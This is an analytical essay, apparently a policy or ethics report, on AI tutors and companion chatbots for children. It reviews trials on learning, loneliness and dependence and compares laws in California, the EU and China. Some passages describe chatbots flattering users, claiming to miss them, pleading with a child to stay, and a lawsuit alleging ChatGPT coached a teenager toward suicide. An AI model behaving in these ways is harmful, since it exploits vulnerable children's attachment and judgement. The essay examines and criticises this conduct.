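In Sierra Leone, teachers used an AI tutor in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and pupils who were already strong gained most. The programme also included pair work and discussion, which may account for some of the gains. A tutor that helps strong pupils more could widen the gap between them and their classmates, which matters if everyone should reach a minimum level of ability.

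The English pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful, although they learned least when they used only the chatbot. Middlebury undergraduates who hadn't been allowed to use AI also misjudged it. They thought it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close. Experience may improve people's judgement of AI, but a fourteen-year-old's preference for a tool is weak evidence that it helps her learn.

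Human supervision may also help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI tutor with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 for seven weeks. Human tutors checked each message before a pupil saw it and approved the vast majority without changes. Pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. Google, which developed the AI, and Eedi, which runs the platform, conducted the trial themselves. It doesn't show how the system would perform without supervision.

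These results support part of the agency view's factual premise. Students often learn less when AI does the work, and a good tutor can sometimes teach them more. The results give much less support to the claim that using AI generally weakens skills, since several trials found gains and many found no difference. They also don't justify a general rule that tutors should withhold answers. The evidence on children's own skills covers mathematics, reading and writing much better than skills such as making up one's own mind about a friend.

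### Loneliness and heavy use among adults

The evidence on attachment comes mostly from adults. In a large study of chatbot use and loneliness, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

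On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but also socialised slightly less. The study can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because every group used one, and holidays or the season could have had the same effect. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence. These associations were small, and because nobody was randomly assigned to use it more, it may be that lonelier people chose to talk to it for longer.

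The random assignment was meant to answer two other questions, about the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, which the researchers registered in advance (Phang et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). For the same daily use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This comparison is imperfect because the assigned topic also affected how long people talked.

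Companion chatbots might have stronger effects than ChatGPT. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it most intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later, whatever their original purpose. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, and in the statistical model, spending less time with people in person accounted for most of this link.

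The survey can't show that chatbots displaced friends, although this is the pattern one would expect if they had. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use, so someone whose friends had moved away that year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and current use, engagement at the start also had no direct association with well-being a year later. And 63% of participants didn't return, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

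Loneliness probably also leads people to chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues of 21 papers, which found links in both directions. The review also criticises the usual measures of AI dependence. Researchers have often adapted them from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and some may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a useful tool. A boy who needs a device to speak might be wrongly rated as addicted on such a scale.

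### Two weeks without AI

A randomised trial published in November 2026 provides better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, the estimated difference between the groups), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the fourteen-day group went back to using AI (β = −0.16).

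About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, rather than as a friend. During the break, some asked other people for help they would normally have gotten from the AI. If that explains the result, a homework helper could affect a child's friendships even if she never becomes attached to it, because asking a chatbot about algebra gives her one less reason to call a classmate.

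The participants knew that they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see people. A break from any absorbing habit might also have the same effect. The trial wasn't designed to study children, who spend most of the day among classmates whether or not they use AI. Still, the trial supports the claim that everyday AI use can displace some human contact, which the earlier correlations couldn't establish.

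### Benefits to isolated people

Companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to one every day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, possibly because the daily questions felt like someone checking on them.

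A two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues was less favourable. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) recounts that nearly 300 first-semester university students texted another new student, chatted with a very supportive AI companion, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The other student was a stranger chosen at random, so a school could try something similar cheaply.

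Other trials with university students found more benefit. Walker and colleagues describe one by Chan and colleagues, in which 134 students spent two weeks either discussing their social problems with an AI companion or keeping a journal. The companion increased students' confidence in dealing with other people. In a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues with 486 undergraduates, a well-being app with AI coaching reduced loneliness and increased students' sense of belonging compared with usual care, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The app was designed to support well-being, so the result may not apply to a companion whose maker earns more the longer people use it.

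Some people who use AI companions are very isolated. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used a GPT-3-based companion were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* discusses a large sample of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. This is also a correlation, and should get no more weight than the correlations that point to harm. Still, taking a warm chatbot away from an isolated person could harm her.

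Companions are not necessarily very habit-forming, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Which adolescents like a warm chatbot

Surveys show that many young people use chatbots for company, but they can't show how this affects young people. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two in three American teens and tweens use chatbots, and many turn to them when stressed, lonely or anxious. How they use chatbots is associated with their mental health, though children who are already troubled may also use them differently.

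Most young people who have an AI companion also have a strong friendship in person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had an AI companion, so at least 26% had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. Some of those friendships may still be weaker than they would have been without the companion.

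One experiment supports a more specific worry. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The chatbot gave much the same advice in both. In one, it also said things like "I care" and promised to be there at any time. In the other, it was kind but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings.

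The children rated the first chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the second 2.83. They also found the first more human and trusted it more. Each child read both conversations in random order, so the style very probably caused these differences. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two equally helpful, although the average ratings were 4.29 for the first and 3.88 for the second. If a company removed the warm phrases, children might therefore find the chatbot a little less helpful as well as feel less attached to it.

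Children who preferred the warmer chatbot had worse relationships with their families and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. This correlation suggests that the children most drawn to such a chatbot may be those with the fewest people to turn to, which is what a vulnerability theorist would fear. But the children only read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, so the experiment can't show whether they would have come to need the chatbot or seen less of their friends.

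People who ground moral protection in vulnerability can therefore cite good evidence that warm language makes adolescents feel closer to a chatbot. They can also cite some evidence, from a trial that didn't focus on children, that AI can displace human contact, as Xu and colleagues feared. But they lack evidence that AI companions cause lasting, harmful dependence in children. The evidence also weakens any claim that companions make most users lonelier, since several trials found short-term relief and others found no difference.

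But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If an AI companion slightly cheered up 99 children and left one unable to manage without it, a trial of those 100 children might report a small average benefit. Goodin's principle would still require the company to protect that child, whatever the average benefit. The company would need evidence about severe cases, which small trials are badly suited to provide.

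### Testing for lasting effects

Neither the vulnerability view nor the agency view can yet rely on evidence about development itself. An effect on development would persist after a pupil stopped using the AI, or change what she could learn next. One bad exam result doesn't show such an effect, because she may catch up by the summer. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term learning gains, and most of the trials they reviewed followed learners for only days or weeks.

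A better study would follow children for several years, starting before most of them used AI regularly. Researchers could assign whole classes, rather than individual children, to different versions of an AI, because a child's friendships also depend on what her friends use. They could compare a tutor that writes answers with one that mainly explains, or a companion that uses endearments with one that doesn't. Researchers then wouldn't have to keep some children away from AI altogether, which would be hard to enforce. Where schools restrict AI at different times, researchers could also compare pupils before and after each change.

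To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the trial would need about 1,570 children to finish in each, and more if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual children. If the same proportion dropped out as in the Character.AI survey, each group would have to start with over 4,200.

The tests should be done without AI, some of them weeks after the children last used it. Researchers could ask the children to write an argument, solve an unfamiliar problem, or decide what to do about a quarrel and explain why. To study dependence, they would also need to learn whether a child could stop using her AI companion without distress, and whom she turned to after stopping. Parents, teachers and friends could help with this, since a child who has lost touch with people may not notice it herself.

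Researchers shouldn't give lonely children a product designed to make them dependent, but they could remove features from products that children already use. With consent from its teenage users and their parents, a company could stop its AI companion from claiming a special bond with a randomly chosen half of them, and let independent researchers follow both groups. If the teenagers whose companion stopped making these claims had closer friendships two years later, the claims would have been doing lasting harm.

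## One chatbot for a thirteen-year-old judged by both groundings

Such trials would take years, but companies have to decide now how a chatbot should treat a thirteen-year-old who uses it for homework and companionship. Six design decisions determine most of its effect on her. The joint view considered here gives separate weight to vulnerability and agency, as Nussbaum's theory does. On this view, the company should protect her from serious harm even if she objects, and a lie or a lost skill counts against the company even if she is happy.

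| Decision | Vulnerability grounding | Agency grounding | Joint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to admit her | Only if the company can meet the needs she may bring | Yes, unless the company can justify excluding her | Yes for homework, and for company only with safeguards |
| Answers or hints | Help that doesn't make her need more help | Help that leaves her able to work alone | Explanations, then practice without the chatbot |
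| Persona and memory | No special bond, and little memory of her feelings | No pretended feelings, and a memory she can inspect | A plain persona that remembers her algebra but not her moods |
| What parents can read | Whatever best protects her | Nothing in secret, and less as she matures | Hours, settings and serious alerts, all known to her |
| Signs of crisis | Get a person to her quickly | Do the same, and be honest about it | Warn her in advance that it may contact someone |
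| How use ends | No guilt, no sudden withdrawal and enough sleep | Easy exit, and less need of the tool over time | A bedtime she helps to set, and notice before any shutdown |

### Whether to let her in

On a vulnerability view, a company should let the girl in only if it can carry out the duties her dependence will create. A start-up that can't deal with a suicidal message at midnight should turn her away, however much she wants an account. An agency theorist would ask the company to justify excluding her, because the chatbot can teach her things and she has some claim to try it. The risk of attachment may justify denying her the companion, but it doesn't justify denying her the algebra tutor.

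California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced a similar choice in 2025 over a bill called AB 1064. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, it would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit exchanges with a child. Newsom vetoed it. In a message reproduced in a California Legislature document, he supported the bill's aim but objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools". No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, so the bill, read strictly, might have excluded minors from most chatbots.

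Under the joint view, the girl would get the tutor now. She could also have the companion once the company had removed its most manipulative features and could respond to an emergency.

### Two errors in an age check

To treat the girl differently from an adult, the company has to know roughly how old she is. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are minors (all numbers here are invented). An age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It puts 180 minors and 40 adults in the children's version and lets 20 minors into the adult version. About 18% of the people in the children's version are adults, and about 2.6% of those in the adult version are minors.

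A vulnerability theorist would compare the harm each error does. A child mistaken for an adult may spend her evenings with a romantic character, whereas a thirty-year-old man mistaken for a child may lose only some convenience, which is a reason to accept more false flags. Suppose a stricter setting catches 95% of minors but flags 15% of adults. It misses 10 minors instead of 20 and restricts 120 adults instead of 40, so for each extra child it protects, eight more adults lose their normal access. This is a good trade if the adults lose only a flirtatious character. It is much worse if the children's version blocks discussion of domestic violence, because some of those adults may need that help.

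An agency theorist would object to simply adding up the harms. Each of the 40 adults has his own complaint, because the company is treating him as someone who can't make his own decisions. The complaint is minor if he can correct the mistake in a minute, and more serious if he has to upload his passport. The 20 minors also matter on this view, partly because the adult version may write whole essays for them before they have learned to write their own.

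On the joint view, the company would try to make both errors less harmful before choosing a setting. If it removes guilt-inducing goodbyes for everyone, the 20 minors are safer and the adults lose nothing of value. UNICEF's *From principles to practice*, an account of discussions with companies, similarly points to minimum protections in every product children use, including those with many adult users. The company would then need the age check for fewer purposes, such as blocking romantic role-play, and it could ask for an age bracket instead of a name and date of birth.

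### Algebra, and an essay due in the morning

Both groundings usually favour explaining the algebra to the girl over doing it for her. A vulnerability theorist would worry that she will panic when she has to take a test without the chatbot. An agency theorist would object to her losing the skill even if she never panicked. Neither theorist has to insist on hints, since students in one trial learned more when they got the answer and an explanation at once. The tutor could show her a worked solution and leave her to solve the next equation alone.

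The groundings conflict more when she is in tears at eleven at night and asks the chatbot to write an essay due the next morning. Writing it would end her distress, which gives a vulnerability theorist some reason to want the chatbot to agree. An agency theorist would want it to refuse, because the girl would hand in an argument she hadn't made and miss the practice of making one. Under the joint view, the chatbot would help her draft a paragraph of her own and a message asking the teacher for another day. If she cried over homework every week, she would need an adult to find out why.

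### A character that remembers her

Giving the chatbot a name and a personality needn't harm or deceive her. Children love characters in novels and know that they are fictional. But if the chatbot says it missed her, it gives her a false reason to return, and an agency theorist would object even if she liked hearing it. A vulnerability theorist would also object to some true statements. If the chatbot truthfully says that it is available all night and never gets tired, a lonely girl might take that as a reason to stop calling her friends. The joint view would leave out both the claim to have missed her and the remarks about its constant availability.

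When the chatbot tutors her, it can choose suitable problems if it remembers that she drops minus signs. Remembering every quarrel with her best friend may help it comfort her better, but it also gives the company a record of when she is easiest to persuade. An agency theorist would add that she should be able to correct that record.

On the joint view, the chatbot would remember her schoolwork but soon forget her personal conversations, and she could inspect and delete what it had stored. The company would then be less likely to notice if she lost touch with her friends, but it wouldn't have to monitor her for months.

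### What her parents can read

The groundings conflict most over parental monitoring. The girl's parents are responsible for her safety, and they can't respond to a danger they don't know about. A vulnerability theorist who considered only the harms her parents might prevent would let them read all her conversations with the chatbot.

But reading her conversations can also harm her. She might be writing about her father's temper, or about liking girls in a family that would punish her for it. If she knows her parents can read her messages, she may stop writing about what worries her most. These are good reasons for a vulnerability theorist to limit access, but they depend on the facts. If her parents were kind and sensible, and could read every message without her ever finding out, secret reading might be the best protection available.

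An agency theorist would still object. The girl believes she is writing in private, and her parents rely on that belief to learn what she has chosen not to tell them. They wrong her even if they discover nothing and she never learns that they looked. The agency view allows some monitoring, such as parents sitting beside a seven-year-old while he types. But at thirteen, the girl can decide for herself whom to trust with many things, so her parents need a specific reason to read her conversations and should tell her they are doing it.

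Under the joint view, the chatbot would show her parents when and how long she used it, let them choose its main settings, and alert them to serious danger. It would keep her conversations private and show her exactly what her parents could see. Even summaries would need care, since "she talked about a boy at school" could reveal almost as much as the conversation. If she had recently harmed herself, her parents could read more for a few weeks, provided that she knew and they agreed on an end date.

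Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* that ethical guidelines for AI offer little help with such joint decisions. They want parents and children to work together, and point out that children may understand the technology better than their parents. When the girl first gets her account, the family could start by agreeing on what should trigger an alert.

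If the conversations are kept private, some parents will miss a danger that a transcript would have revealed, and a vulnerability theorist may reasonably think this risk too great. The case for privacy is weaker at nine, but it is fairly strong at thirteen, when parents can ask their daughter how she is and she needs practice in deciding what to tell them.

### Emergencies and goodbyes

If the girl writes that she has swallowed pills, both groundings require the chatbot to get a person to her as fast as it can. She could die, which is reason enough for a vulnerability theorist. An agency theorist can add that a decision made in despair is probably not her settled choice, and that death would end her ability to make choices.

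The groundings can still disagree about honesty. If telling her about an alert might make her run away before help came, a vulnerability theorist would want the chatbot to keep quiet. An agency theorist would want her to have known from the first day that the chatbot might contact someone. A joint view can satisfy both by having the chatbot warn her in advance and tell her again when it sends an alert, unless telling her then would put her in immediate danger. She could also name an aunt for the chatbot to contact if she was unsafe at home.

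Most distress is less urgent. If she writes that she can't face school tomorrow, an immediate message to her mother may only teach her not to write such things. The chatbot should ask what happened and whether she has told anyone else.

A thirteen-year-old should be able to end an ordinary conversation easily. A chatbot that pleads with her to stay exploits her attachment and bypasses her judgement, so it is wrong on both groundings. Vulnerability and agency theorists disagree more about an automatic cut-off at ten o'clock. A vulnerability theorist can defend it because the girl needs sleep, while an agency theorist would prefer that the girl choose the time herself earlier in the day, when she is calm. On the joint view, she would choose the time within a limit set by her parents, and the chatbot would never cut her off during an emergency.

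The company may also discontinue the character she talks to. A month's notice and a copy of her conversations would let her decide what to do next, which is much of what an agency theorist would ask for. If she had nobody else to talk to, a vulnerability theorist would ask for more, such as help finding a person before the character disappeared.

### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the Dutch law firm Holla's *The AI Act explained*, the ban applies only if the system also seriously distorts a person's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

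The wording therefore uses both grounds, since "vulnerabilities" and "harm" come from the vulnerability ground and the concern with distorted behaviour fits the agency ground. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the provision and the neighbouring ban on manipulation as meant to keep people able to make autonomous decisions.

The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, so it is narrower than either grounding would be alone. A companion that used the girl's age and loneliness to keep her awake every night until she became ill might well fall under it. A tutor that lied to her about how much her classmates had revised probably wouldn't, if the lie helped her pass. A chatbot that wrote all her essays probably wouldn't either, unless a regulator counted the lost skill as significant harm.

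### California's first law and its replacement

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's companion chatbot law, is mostly about preventing harm and informing users. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A general chatbot that the girl uses for both algebra and company could fit that definition. The company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell her she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material.

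The crisis rules rely on vulnerability. The disclosures can also serve agency, because the girl can judge a reply better if she knows where it comes from. But a reminder every three hours does little for either ground if she uses the chatbot for two hours every night.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law defended it mainly as a way to keep children safe.

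Its main duties towards children start on 1 July 2027. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers nearly all the decisions about the thirteen-year-old:

- A company must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone.
- By default, a child can use the company's companion chatbots for one hour at a time and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no lasting memory of her conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.
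- The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of her or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.
- It must also take such measures against excessive flattery, claims that the chatbot has emotions, and attempts to discourage her from taking a break.

In the invented example, a company that skipped the age check would miss no minors but would start all 800 adults with the children's protections. Adults could change those settings only once the company actually knew their age.

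SB 1119 draws on agency as well as vulnerability. It defines a "dark pattern" as a design that substantially impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". It also restricts flattery and encouragement of emotional reliance, and public prosecutors can seek penalties for such violations without proving that a particular child suffered. But a child who sues over emotional harm must show serious distress, so a girl who was content with her dependence would probably have no claim for it.

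The law's crisis rules come close to the joint view. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a parent with a linked account, give the child a direct route to a helpline, or both. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell her it is doing so. But if the company later learns that she has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, and the law doesn't repeat either safeguard there. The law also preserves any right parents already have to request their child's data, so her conversations may be less private than its other rules suggest.

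SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors. Most Californian laws take effect in the January after they are signed, and the text sets no later date for the deletion. The three-hour reminders are still compulsory in December 2026, but the requirement apparently lapses on 1 January, six months before the stricter rules begin. Companies can keep the reminders voluntarily, and the general suicide procedure remains in force.

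### China's rules on human-like services

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, they cover services that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction. Learning services without such interaction are exempt. The girl's algebra tutor would be exempt on its own, but a chatbot that also offered her continuing emotional support probably would not.

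Under these rules, no minor may have a virtual partner or relative. Because the girl is under 14, she needs a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. A company must switch her to a minors' mode with time limits. Her parents can receive safety alerts, see summaries of her use, block particular characters and limit spending. In a life-threatening emergency, the company must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

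The wording relies mainly on vulnerability. Companies may not pander to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships, and they may not make it a goal of the service to replace human contact. The ban on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions is closer to an agency view, but it applies only if the decisions harm the users' lawful rights and interests. Companies must also let users leave easily and may not keep talking to stop them from leaving, a rule that either grounding would support. Some content restrictions, such as the bans on undermining national unity or "socialist core values", protect neither children's safety nor their agency.

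In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) compares an earlier draft of the Chinese rules with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws leave users to make their own rational choices and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese regulation recognises that users are vulnerable in these relationships. This contrast fits SB 243 fairly well, but not SB 1119, which limits flattery and emotional reliance long before anyone is in danger.

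In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Chinese measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose considering users' mental state as well. This would help severely depressed adults, whom the rules for minors and older people don't cover. It would also require companies to find out which users are ill, which creates privacy risks.

### UNICEF, schools and company policies

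UNICEF's non-binding *Guidance on AI and children*, whose third version appeared in 2025, derives ten requirements from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Together they reflect both vulnerability and agency. The requirements on safety and privacy largely address children's vulnerability, while the one on preparing children for a future with AI also builds their agency. Another covers their best interests, development and well-being. The list doesn't settle whether the girl's parents may read her messages, since her safety, privacy and development could each support a different answer.

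Schools have made much blunter rules. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A ban is compatible with either grounding, since it could be a precaution against unknown harms or a way to give children time to learn to write unaided. New York's ban leaves more room for older students' growing competence. Los Angeles treats a seventeen-year-old like a six-year-old, which is hard to defend on agency grounds unless the moratorium is short. Neither policy would stop the girl from confiding in a chatbot at home.

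Developers' policies also differ. In autumn 2025 Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be adults, and Character.AI announced it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. Both policies fit a vulnerability grounding, though they also reduce the companies' legal risk. OpenAI allowed users from the age of 13. AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, an Associated Press story from October 2025, reports that OpenAI was introducing parental controls, and that OpenAI and Meta were changing how their chatbots responded to distressed teenagers.

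When OpenAI launched its parental controls, it said parents could set quiet hours and switch off memory but couldn't read their child's conversations, though it might alert them to a serious risk. This is close to the joint view. OpenAI later supported Adam's Law, and Lecher quotes its reason, which was that the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". That reason appeals to both grounds, although continued access also keeps teenagers as OpenAI's customers.
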